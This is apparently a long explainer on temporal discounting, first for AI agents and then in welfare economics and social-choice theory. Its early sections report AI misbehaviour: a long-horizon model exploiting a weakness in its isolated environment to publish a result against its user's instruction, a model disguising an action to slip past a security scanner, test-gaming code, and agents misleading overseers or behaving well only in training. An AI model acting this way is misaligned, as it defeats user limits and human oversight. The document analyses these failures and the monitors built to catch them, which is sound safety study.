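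Designers can also compromise by optimising over the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. Unlike exponential discounting, this can give nearby rewards nearly full weight while giving none to rewards beyond the cut-off. In the camera task, a longer window helped when the approval was noisy, but made the agent more likely to block the camera. The effect of window length is not always so regular. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which a one-step agent earns the maximum of 91, while a two-step agent earns −91 because it follows a path that looks better only over two steps. A moving window can also make an agent abandon its own plans.

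One-step training also does not guarantee that an agent will never carry out a longer scheme. The early steps of a scheme may earn approval for other reasons and leave the agent in a position where the final step earns immediate reward. A single step can do harm by itself. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small to have an unacceptable effect, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

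### Open problems for one-step agents

An agent that cares only about its reward in the current episode may still act in ways that benefit later episodes. Suppose that pressing a button adds 1 to the reward in this episode but subtracts 10 from the reward in the next. The agent should press it, unless it reasons that the agent in the previous episode thinks exactly as it does. In that case, if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it gives up 1 but avoids losing 10. Agents that reason this way would cooperate across episodes.

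Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose the loss of 10 falls only on episodes after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. If it assumes that all the other agents choose as it does, it will refrain whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is in one of those later episodes. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from real use might behave well in training because of something it could gain in real use.

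An agent that considers only what its own action causes would press the button, because it can't change what its predecessor did. Common training methods strengthen individual actions that earn more reward, so they should push agents towards this behaviour. Selecting the most successful agents from a population could instead favour those that help their successors. An agent that considers only the effects of its own action might also see an advantage in rewriting itself to reason differently.

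Researchers can reward a network only for the current step during training, but they have no reliable way to make it care only about that step. They also don't yet know how to check whether a trained network reasons this way.

### The demand for long-running agents

Meanwhile, developers are building agents that work on much longer tasks. A common measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes in about half of its attempts. For software tasks, Levine reports that this had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026, after doubling roughly every seven months since 2019 and faster recently. This measures ability rather than patience, since an agent could complete a sixteen-hour task without caring about anything that happens afterwards. But to complete the task, the agent must make early sacrifices for later results, which heavy discounting discourages.

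OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, the same model that disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment so that it could publish a result, although the user had told it to share the result only inside the company.

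Discounting could hardly have prevented this without making the model useless. With a half-life of one day, an hour's delay reduces a reward by only 3%. A half-life of one hour would halve the reward, but a reward at the end of a week-long project would then have an initial weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹, so the agent would abandon the project for almost any immediate reward. Designers could reward progress along the way, but then someone has to judge what counts as progress, as in MONA.

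OpenAI also found that a series of actions could lead to an unacceptable result even when each action looked harmless. It paused access to the model, used the failures to create new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention since. This approach leaves the agent's horizon long and tries to catch harmful plans as they develop. MONA would remove the reward for such plans, but an overseer, human or automated, would have to judge every action in training, and an agent that acts once a minute takes about 10,000 actions in a week.

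The model also became worse at retaining its instructions during long runs, until OpenAI trained it specifically to retain them. If a designer only tells an agent to ignore everything after Friday, the instruction may therefore lose its effect before Friday.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected this to change as agents got better at avoiding detection. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model disguised an action to get it past a security scanner, but it openly explained this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so people could still find out. MONA is also easier to justify for some long tasks than for others. Mathematicians can check a proof however the agent found it, so rewarding the outcome is fairly safe. But if an agent manages a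 company's finances for a year, the outcome may look good because the agent has hidden losses.

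## Is it defensible to count later welfare for less?

An agent with a low discount factor may apply it to other people's welfare as well as to its own plans. If it managed a health budget or designed flood defences, it would then count a later death for less than an earlier one. Most moral philosophers who have written on the subject reject such discounting, while many economists accept a mild form of it. Their disagreement greatly affects estimates of how much climate change matters.

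### The case for temporal impartiality

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that a pleasure is not worth more merely because it comes sooner. He extended this from one person's life to everyone's, arguing that, from an impartial point of view, the value of people's happiness does not depend on when they live. He acknowledged that we are less certain how our actions will affect future people, and even whether there will be any.

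The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Ramsey was a utilitarian, but some critics of utilitarianism share his view. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that John Rawls, a prominent critic, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. Another critic, Simon Caney, argues that living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

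Economists usually write the annual rate of pure time preference as δ and multiply the weight of welfare by a discount factor of 1/(1 + δ) for each year of delay. At δ = 1%, a death in 500 years counts for about 1/145 as much as a death now. At 3%, it counts for less than 1/2,000,000 as much.

In "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit imagine a 21-year-old who learns that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, Cleopatra could have counted that death as about one 700-millionth of a death in her own time.

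Cowen and Parfit answer most defences of discounting by arguing that a planner should weigh each underlying reason directly instead of using a discount rate as a proxy. Later effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, and we have closer ties to our children than to remote descendants, but these things correlate only roughly with time.

### Discounting money and discounting welfare

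Impartialists can still discount money if they expect later people to be richer. The Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, separates this from pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the annual discount rate for money, or more exactly for consumption.
- δ is the rate of pure time preference.
- g is the annual growth of consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η = 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η = 2, it does a quarter as much.

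If consumption grows by a small percentage g in a year, the benefit of an extra dollar falls by about ηg. Pure time preference lowers the weight on that benefit by a further δ, so the discount rate r is about ηg + δ.

Suppose δ = 0, η = 1 and g = 2%. In 100 years people will be about seven times as rich, so an extra dollar will do about a seventh as much good as it does now. A year of severe pain will still count as much as it does now, because ηg applies only to consumption. If people become poorer, g is negative and an impartial planner counts later dollars for more than present ones.

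Under ideal conditions, r also equals the return on safe investments, since people would otherwise gain by saving more or less. A government can therefore set its discount rate either by choosing values for the ethical terms on the right-hand side or by looking up market returns. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes these as the two dominant approaches.

### Stern, Nordhaus and a harm 100 years away

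The British economist Nicholas Stern took the ethical approach in his 2006 review of climate change for the UK government, while the American economist William Nordhaus relied on market returns. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Stern's central discount rate for money as 1.4% and Nordhaus's as 4.5%. Stern set δ, the rate at which later welfare is discounted, at 0.1%, and Nordhaus set it at 1.5%. Under the Ramsey rule, the remainder of each man's rate for money comes from growing wealth.

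| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Growing wealth, ηg | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Discount rate for money, r | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Weight of welfare 100 years away | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $12,300 |

Stern would therefore spend about twenty times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Pure time preference accounts for a factor of about four, and the allowance for growing wealth accounts for a factor of about five. Only the factor of four applies to harms that are themselves losses of welfare, such as pain.

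There is a good argument for Nordhaus's approach. If ordinary investments earn 4.5% a year, $12,300 invested today will grow to $1 million in 100 years. Spending more than $12,300 today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years seems wasteful, because investing the same money could leave the victims better off. But this holds only if someone invests the money and eventually pays the victims, and only if money can make up for what they lost. Market returns also reflect how people treat their own later consumption, which does not determine what they owe to others.

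### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. Of the 627 they contacted, 185 gave numbers in the main survey. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. About 38% of respondents put it between 0 and 0.1%, close to Stern's view. Welfare 100 years away has a weight of 0.61 at the median rate and 0.0005 at 8%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero, but the survey does not support that claim.

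The economists agreed more about the discount rate for money. Their median recommendation was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable. Few simply applied the Ramsey rule. Putting each economist's own values into the rule gives an average rate of 3.48%, but they recommended 2.27% on average. Those who commented on uncertainty or environmental scarcity tended to recommend lower rates.

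Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 gave any numbers. Among those who answered the question about δ, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. Yet the philosophers' average discount rate for money was also 2.27%, and all but one accepted 2%.

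The two groups can agree on r while disagreeing about δ because a difference in η can offset the difference in δ. To compare climate policies, Nesje and colleagues used a median δ of 0.075% and η of 1.25 for the philosophers, and 0.5% and 1 for the economists. If consumption grows by 1.7% a year, both pairs give a discount rate of about 2.2%. In their climate model, both led to warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century. But the two pairs would no longer agree if growth stopped, or if the choice directly concerned lives instead of money.

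### How much can impartiality demand?

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave one of the strongest defences of pure time preference in 1999. He found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but thought this would require any one generation to save an unacceptable share of its income. Suppose that giving up one unit of welfare now would provide 0.001 units in every later year. Without discounting, the total benefit exceeds the sacrifice after 1,000 years, so the present generation should make it, and so should the next generation if it has a similar opportunity. At δ = 1%, the later benefits are worth only 0.1 units in total, so neither generation has to make the sacrifice.

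Ramsey had reached a similar conclusion himself. He assumed that welfare has a maximum, which he called Bliss, and showed that a nation should save until

saving × value of an extra pound = Bliss − present welfare

In Ramsey's illustration, Bliss is 8 and a family has an income of £500. If it spends £200, its welfare is 3 and an extra pound of spending would add about 1/60. The rule requires the family to save the other £300, since 300/60 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

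How much pure time preference reduces the burden of saving depends on the economy. Suppose all income is a 4% return on capital. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption should then grow by (r − δ)/η per year, which requires saving a share (r − δ)/(ηr) of income. With δ = 0.1% and η = 1, this share is 97.5%. Raising δ to 1.5% reduces it only to 62.5%, while raising η to 3 instead reduces it to 32.5%. In this model, an impartialist can therefore avoid extreme saving by giving more weight to the fact that later people will be richer. Wages and technical progress would lower all these figures.

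This reply would still place heavy demands on rich people today, though for a different reason. At η = 3, a dollar does 1,000 times as much good for someone ten times poorer, so the rich would have to give far more to people who are poor now.

Cowen and Parfit respond that if no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should say so directly. A limit on sacrifice and a discount rate differ in their consequences when helping later people is cheap. Suppose a small repair to a waste store would prevent 100 deaths in 500 years and cost about as much as saving one life today. At δ = 1%, those deaths count for less than one present death, so the repair isn't worth making. A limit on sacrifice would not excuse failing to make the repair, because the burden is so small. Arrow's argument therefore supports limiting what morality can demand better than it supports giving later welfare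 less weight.

### Ties to people near in time

Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers without thinking that strangers matter less. Mogensen answers Caney that a generation could likewise favour its children over its grandchildren, and its grandchildren over remote descendants, without assigning anyone a lower moral status. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship".

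Parfit objected that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm on people. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your own child.

A second objection limits how far such discounting can go. Family ties add to the concern we owe everyone, so even a remote descendant should not count for less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate eventually violates this. At 1.5% a year, one person alive today counts for as much as 1,710 descendants 500 years from now. Mogensen points out that accepting this would mean valuing one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty.

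Kinship also gives no reason to count the welfare of future strangers for less than that of present strangers. Someone in a rich country, for example, may have to choose between helping poor people abroad now and protecting poor people abroad from later climate damage. If they have no ties to either group, they cannot appeal to kinship to favour one over the other.

Mogensen answers that some decisions are for everyone alive to make together. He imagines two parents who each have a child drowning, with a stranger drowning nearby. Neither parent can save anyone alone, but together they can save two of the three. Together they have most reason to save their two children, even though each is indifferent between the other's child and the stranger. Similarly, everyone alive today may together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones, because the next generation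 consists of their children. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this group and whether it can have reasons as a group. Even if it can, the argument supports discounting in joint decisions, such as a global climate agreement, much more than discounting by a company or a single government.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the stronger view that nearness in time itself always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, someone can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000, a choice that requires a discount rate above about 0.26% a year.

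Lloyd explains the duty in terms of what people can still influence. Someone in the bunker and someone in the first town five days later can influence nearly all the same future events. By the time the second missile hits, 70 years of events will be beyond anyone's influence. Lloyd argues that sharing responsibility for the same future creates a special obligation, somewhat as friendship does. It is not obvious why sharing it should have this effect, and he admits that he can't yet precisely define how much the futures people can influence overlap. His argument also does not apply to infants or animals that are not moral agents.

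Like Mogensen, Lloyd rejects a constant rate. At 1% a year, saving one person today would outweigh saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now. He thinks the weight of later lives must instead level off above zero, because we owe something even to complete strangers. But if the weights depend on delay, this floor makes them inconsistent over time. Suppose the weight of a life t years away is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ᵗ. Today, saving 110 people in 120 years ranks above saving 100 people in 100 years, by 59.9 to 56.6. A hundred years later, saving the 100 ranks higher, by 100 to 91.7.

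Ramsey saw this problem 27 years before Strotz published his theorem. He kept the rate constant because a higher rate for the first fifty years would make people in 2000 disagree with their ancestors about the relative importance of 2000 and 2050. Mogensen replies that a society consists of different people at different times, and that disagreement between them is no more irrational than disagreement between two neighbours. Lloyd argues that even one person's duties can change predictably, for example when they remarry. Mogensen's reply doesn't apply to an AI agent that operates continuously under one set of weights, since no new generation takes over its decisions.

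### Respect for people's own preferences

Another defence is that people prefer earlier benefits. If a government should respect its citizens' preferences, it seems presumptuous to overrule this one. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) gives the example of a basketball fan who badly wants the New York Knicks to win a title in 2022 and thinks a title in 2030 would not be nearly as good. This preference may be irrational, but a theory that counts people's preferences has to count it. The post also accepts that pain at the dentist will be just as real when it comes, so the argument is weaker if welfare consists of pleasure and pain.

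But the fan's preference concerns the fan's own satisfaction, and discounting other people's welfare needs a different justification. Greene (2024) argues in *Social bias, not time bias* that people care less about future generations because of social distance, meaning that those people are strangers, and not because of time itself. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*. Among the 5,801 students they tested in 12 countries, how much students favoured people close to them predicted their concern for future generations better than their impatience did, although both mattered. If Greene is right, a planner who discounts future generations' welfare because people are impatient about their own money is relying on the wrong preference.

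People's answers to direct questions about later lives are also hard to interpret. Lloyd reviews a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution would be equally bad whether it happened next year or in 100 years. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. In another question, 80% preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 now and none later. Frederick warned that some questions may have implied that later lives should count for less, and that respondents may have doubted that the later lives would be saved.

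Even a perfect survey would leave out the people with most at stake, because those not yet born cannot answer it. Policymakers can claim to respect everyone concerned when they follow present people's preferences about their own lives, but not when they discount the welfare of later generations.

### The chance of extinction

Impartialists accept one reason to discount that applies to welfare as well as money. Humanity may not exist in 500 years, so a benefit planned for that date may reach nobody. A constant annual risk of extinction acts as an exponential discount rate, just as an agent's own chance of ending does. Stern's δ of 0.1% accounts for this risk and includes no pure time preference. In the surveys, extinction was the most common reason that both economists and philosophers gave for a δ above zero.

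The dispute is over the size of the risk and whether it will last.

| Constant annual risk | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Average time until extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1 million years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| 0.2% | 18% | 500 years |
| 1.5% | 78% | 67 years |

Stern's figure implies almost a one in ten chance of extinction this century, and an economist in the survey suggested a figure of 0.2%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year, though this includes disasters that leave survivors with no hope of recovery. He put the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at only about one in 10,000 per century, which matches the first row. Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% is far too high to be a plausible extinction risk, so most of it would have to be pure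 time preference.

If the present danger is temporary, the discount rate should fall once it has passed. Lloyd quotes an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of at least 10¹⁵ expected future people, which assumes 10 billion people per century and at least a 1% chance that civilisation lasts about a billion years. With the same population and a permanent risk of 0.1% a year, the expected number is only about 10¹¹. Two people who give every life equal weight can therefore disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the size of the future.

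Extinction risk also differs from pure time preference in its implications for preventing extinction. Suppose a policy lowers this year's risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk is otherwise 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years, so the policy adds 0.1 years on average. Adding a pure time preference of 1.5% a year reduces the value of that future to about 62 present years and the policy's benefit to about 0.006 present years, which weakens the case for reducing the risk.

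Disasters that leave survivors need separate treatment. Ramsey considered wars and earthquakes the most serious factor missing from his theory, because they can destroy savings as well as the interest on them. But survivors would be poorer, so any savings that reached them would do more good. For this reason, uncertainty about future growth usually lowers the discount rate for money. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that it lowers the rate by about one percentage point on average worldwide.

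### What a designer's choice of γ expresses

A designer can believe in temporal impartiality and still build an agent that discounts. The forum essay *In Defence of Temporal Discounting in Longtermist Ethics* distinguishes a criterion for judging outcomes from a procedure for deciding what to do. The designer might give later lives equal weight when judging outcomes, but set the agent's discount factor γ to 0.99 per day because they distrust the agent and want long schemes to be less attractive to it.

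If an agent allocates real resources, its discount factor affects people's welfare, whatever the designer meant by it. With γ = 0.99 per day, an agent whose reward is the number of lives saved would save one patient today instead of 39 patients a year from now. Lloyd discusses a health service that can buy a patented drug now or wait ten years until the patent expires, when the same budget will save more people. The philosopher James Wilson estimates that pure time preference would typically have to be at least 3% a year to justify buying now. The agent with γ = 0.99 per day gives a life ten years away a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, so it would buy now to save one person even if waiting would save everyone on Earth.

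None of the ethical defences supports discounting this steep. The highest δ that any economist recommended to Drupp and colleagues was 8% a year. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9998 per day and an effective horizon of 13 years, compared with 100 days for this agent. The median recommendation of 0.5% gives a horizon of about 200 years, which would do little to deter a scheme that takes months. The defences based on special ties also justify discounting only by people who have those ties. An AI agent has no children or grandchildren to favour, and if it acts for people who do, the weights should reflect those people's ties.

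Designers could separate the two roles of γ by using MONA, the training method that replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval. The overseer could score each proposed budget by the number of lives it will save, counting lives equally whatever the date. But any effect on later patients that the overseer failed to predict would not influence the agent's choice.

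## Can a bounded objective treat all times alike?

A designer who believes in temporal impartiality may still want an agent with a bounded objective, but over an endless future, no weighted sum of rewards can be both impartial and bounded. If swapping the rewards of two dates must never change the total, every date needs the same weight. With a weight of 0.001, for example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1,000 after a million steps and eventually passes any limit. A smaller positive weight only delays this. A weight of zero keeps the total finite but makes every reward irrelevant.

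Economists have looked for ways other than a weighted sum to turn a stream of rewards into a number. They usually treat each step as a generation and its reward as that generation's welfare, but their theorems apply equally to an agent's rewards.

### The impossibility theorems

The theorems ask for a score that gives every endless stream one number and meets two conditions:

- Finite anonymity: rearranging the rewards of finitely many dates never changes the score.
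- Strong Pareto: if one stream has at least as much reward as another on every date, and more on at least one, it has the higher score.

The rearrangements must be finite because no score can satisfy strong Pareto and also stay the same under every infinite rearrangement. For example, the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains infinitely many 0s and 1s, so an infinite rearrangement can turn it into 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which differs from the original only by a gain at the first step. Strong Pareto requires the new stream to score higher.

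Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous score meets both conditions. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) specifies that continuity here means the score changes only slightly if no date's reward changes by more than a tiny amount. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, Basu and Mitra (2003) proved that even a discontinuous score cannot meet both conditions if a reward can take at least two different values. Their result covers both bounded and unbounded scores, because a formula can map any score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the streams.

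One proof uses only rewards of 0 and 1. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be numbered, so each step can be matched with its own fraction, with every fraction used. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let X(r) be the stream with reward 1 at every step whose fraction is below r and 0 at every other step. Let Y(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, Y(r) scores higher than X(r), which leaves a gap between their scores.

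Let s be a number larger than r. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so X(s) has a 1 at infinitely many steps where X(r) has a 0. If the extra 1 in Y(r) is not already at one of those steps, we can move it to one by swapping two dates, which leaves the score unchanged. The rearranged stream is never higher than X(s) and is often lower, so X(s) scores higher than Y(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two overlap. But every gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score can exist.

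### Asking for less

A natural response is to weaken strong Pareto. In *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) required the score to rise only when infinitely many dates improve, and found that no score satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity. Even weaker conditions work for some kinds of reward. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) describes a score equal to the reward on the worst date. If rewards are whole numbers from 1 upward, this score rises whenever every date improves. No score that satisfies finite anonymity does so if rewards can take any value between 0 and 1.

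Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require the score to rise when all but finitely many dates improve and none gets worse. They prove that such a score exists if and only if the possible rewards do not include a set ordered like the integers, which go on endlessly in both directions. Such a score therefore exists when the possible rewards are the whole numbers from 1 upward, but not when they are all the numbers between 0 and 1, which include the sequence …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ….

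For whole-number rewards, Dubey and Laguzzi construct a score between 0 and 1. Of two reward streams, the one with fewer steps at the lowest possible reward scores higher. If the counts are equal, we compare the counts for the next-lowest reward, and so on, but the streams tie if we reach a reward that occurs infinitely often in both. The score is bounded and impartial, but some of its rankings are strange. A stream with the lowest reward at the first step and a million units at every later step scores below a stream that always gives the second-lowest reward.

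An agent could instead rank the streams without scoring them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both original conditions exist. As *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) explains, a general theorem guarantees that the partial ranking implied by the two conditions can be extended to a complete one. The theorem does not specify how to rank the remaining pairs. Zame (2007) shows in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that no one can explicitly describe a complete ranking that has no cycles and satisfies finite anonymity and Pareto. The axioms behind nearly all of formal economics are not enough to determine whether one exists. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by showing that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set, an object that mathematicians cannot construct explicitly.

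Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title, show that Zame's first theorem is false but the error does not affect the paper's main results. Dubey and Laguzzi also prove that, under their weaker condition, complete rankings are non-constructive whenever their score does not exist. A designer therefore cannot program an agent to compare all endless streams in this way.

### Four ways out

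Other criteria meet only some of the theorems' conditions. Suppose stream A repeats the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 forever, and stream B repeats 0, 1, 1, 0. The table compares them, first as they are and then with A's rewards from the first 1,000 steps, which total 500 units, set to zero.

| Criterion | A or B? | After A's loss | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unranked | B | Completeness and a numerical score |
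| Long-run average | Tie | Tie | Any finite gain or loss |
| Half discounted at γ = 0.99, half long-run average | A, by 0.000025 | B, by 0.25 | Finite anonymity |
| Equal weights up to step 1,000,000 | Tie | B, by 500 | Everything after the last step |

Under overtaking, one stream is better than another if its running total stays ahead from some step onward. This ranking satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. But A is ahead after the first step, B after the third and A again after the fifth, and the lead keeps switching, so neither overtakes the other. An agent that uses overtaking may therefore have to choose between options it cannot compare. Crespo and colleagues (2007) also proved in a working paper that no numerical score can preserve the overtaking ranking.

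The long-run average gives both streams 0.5. A's loss lowers its average by 0.5 after 1,000 steps, by 0.0005 after a million, and not at all in the limit. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that this criterion ignores all reward received in any finite period. The score is bounded whenever rewards are, but the agent is maximally patient. It would accept any temporary loss for the smallest permanent improvement, so delay and sacrifice would not deter it from a scheme. It also loses nothing by starting work a thousand years late, which is why Hutter calls immortal agents "lazy".

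In 1996, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a criterion meant to prevent either the near future or the distant future from deciding every comparison on its own. It adds a discounted sum of rewards to a term that depends only on the long run, such as the long-run average. The discounted sum makes A's loss count, and the long-run term gives weight to the distant future. But early dates still have more weight, so swapping the rewards of steps 1 and 1,000 can change the score.

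An agent that maximises this mixture may have no best plan. Suppose it earns 1 per step and can make a permanent change that yields nothing for 100 steps and 1.1 per step afterward. With the equal mixture in the table, never changing is worth 1, and changing immediately is worth only 0.75. Changing after 178 or more steps is better than never changing, but waiting longer always reduces the discounted loss and leaves the long-run benefit intact. At every step the agent therefore gains by postponing the change, but if it postpones forever, it loses the benefit.

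The remaining option is to assume a finite future. The plain total up to a fixed last step is bounded and satisfies both conditions. But the designer has to choose that step in advance, and the choice can affect even small comparisons. A and B tie if the last step is 1,000,000, but A wins if it is 1,000,001 and B wins if it is 1,000,003.

A more serious problem with weighting all times equally is that it makes the stakes very large. An agent that gives equal weight to a billion steps will sacrifice about a million steps of reward to raise all later rewards by 0.1%. With γ = 0.99, it would sacrifice less than a tenth of one step of reward. If an impartial agent counts lives and expects 10¹⁵ future people, it values a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all as much as saving 1,000 people for certain. Dividing the total by 10¹⁵ would keep the score between 0 and 1 but would not change any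 of the agent's choices.

### Blackwell optimality

Many decision problems do not require an agent to compare every imaginable stream. Suppose there are finitely many situations, finitely many actions in each, and fixed probabilities of moving from one situation to another. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that at least one policy is then best for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, also maximises the long-run average reward.

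Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. In such a problem, the agent needs to consider only policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, and there are finitely many of them. The discounted value of each policy is one polynomial in γ divided by another, so any two policies have equal values either at every γ or at only finitely many. Above the highest γ at which the values of any two policies cross, the order of the policies never changes, so a policy that is best there stays best all the way to 1.

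For γ near 1, the value of a policy has a simple form, as Dewanto and Gallagher explain:

discounted value = g/(1 − γ) + b + e

Here g is the long-run average reward, b is the policy's bias (its temporary gains and losses), and e shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so policies are ranked first by their long-run average. If two policies have the same average, they are ranked by their temporary gains and losses. A's loss of 500 units therefore counts under Blackwell optimality, even though it doesn't affect the long-run average.

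This comes close to impartiality but does not reach it. For every γ below 1, a reward of 1 at the first step is worth more than the same reward at the second. Stream A is also worth more than B, by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²), which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999. An agent with γ close enough to 1 will wait for even a slightly larger reward, but it still prefers the earlier of two equal rewards.

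### How close is close enough?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that returns to the same fork forever. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 at the end of a five-step route. If both routes take five steps, going right has twice the average reward. But the reward on the right arrives four steps later, so the agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ is more than 1, which requires γ above 0.84. A longer route or a smaller difference in reward requires a higher γ. The table gives the effective horizon at which the agent starts to prefer the later reward.

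| Extra delay | Later reward is twice as large | Later reward is 1% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 6.3 steps | 402 steps |
| 100 steps | 145 steps | 10,050 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 1,443 steps | 100,500 steps |

So no single γ below 1 is enough for every problem. Raising γ also doesn't always bring the agent steadily closer to the right choice. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses between gaining 1 unit now and a delayed option that gains 6 units at the next step but loses 8 at the step after. It takes the 1 unit if γ is below 0.25, the delayed option if γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the 1 unit again if γ is above 0.5. They prove that in other problems the best choice can switch back and forth any number of times.

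Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, based on the number of situations and the precision of the rewards and probabilities. This value is extremely conservative. For a problem with only two situations, no chance events and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, their formula gives an effective horizon of about 26 million steps. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain tighter bounds for a class of two-player games that includes one-player problems. But some problems do need very long horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues cite cases with chance events in which the required horizon roughly doubles with every three situations added.

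Setting γ extremely close to 1 slows learning, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a computer's limited precision can then hide the small differences that separate a Blackwell-optimal policy from others with the same average reward. In one of their tests, an agent navigating a small grid needed a γ of only about 0.83, and higher values just slowed its learning.

If the number of situations is infinite, there may be no threshold of γ above which a single plan is always best. In Hutter's example, the reward keeps rising while the agent waits, and the best time to act moves later without limit as γ approaches 1.

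### The case for average reward

Naik and colleagues conclude that agents with continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre, should maximise average reward directly. Their main argument concerns agents that face too many situations to store a separate choice for each, and so need a compact policy, such as a neural network, that treats similar situations alike. One network may then have a higher discounted value than another in some situations and a lower value in others, and discounting alone does not determine which is better overall.

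To compare them, a designer has to decide how much each situation matters. Weighting only the starting situation gives the beginning of the agent's life too much importance, since the agent may never return there. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each situation by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The expected reward at every step is then the policy's average reward, g, so the weighted discounted value is

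g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ)

The discount factor multiplies every policy's weighted value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy ranks highest. At γ = 0.5, going left at the fork has a weighted value of 0.4 and going right has 0.8. Yet an agent at the fork with the same γ would go left, because the later reward counts for only 0.125 from there. Going right has the higher weighted value because that value also includes the moments when the agent is already close to the larger reward.

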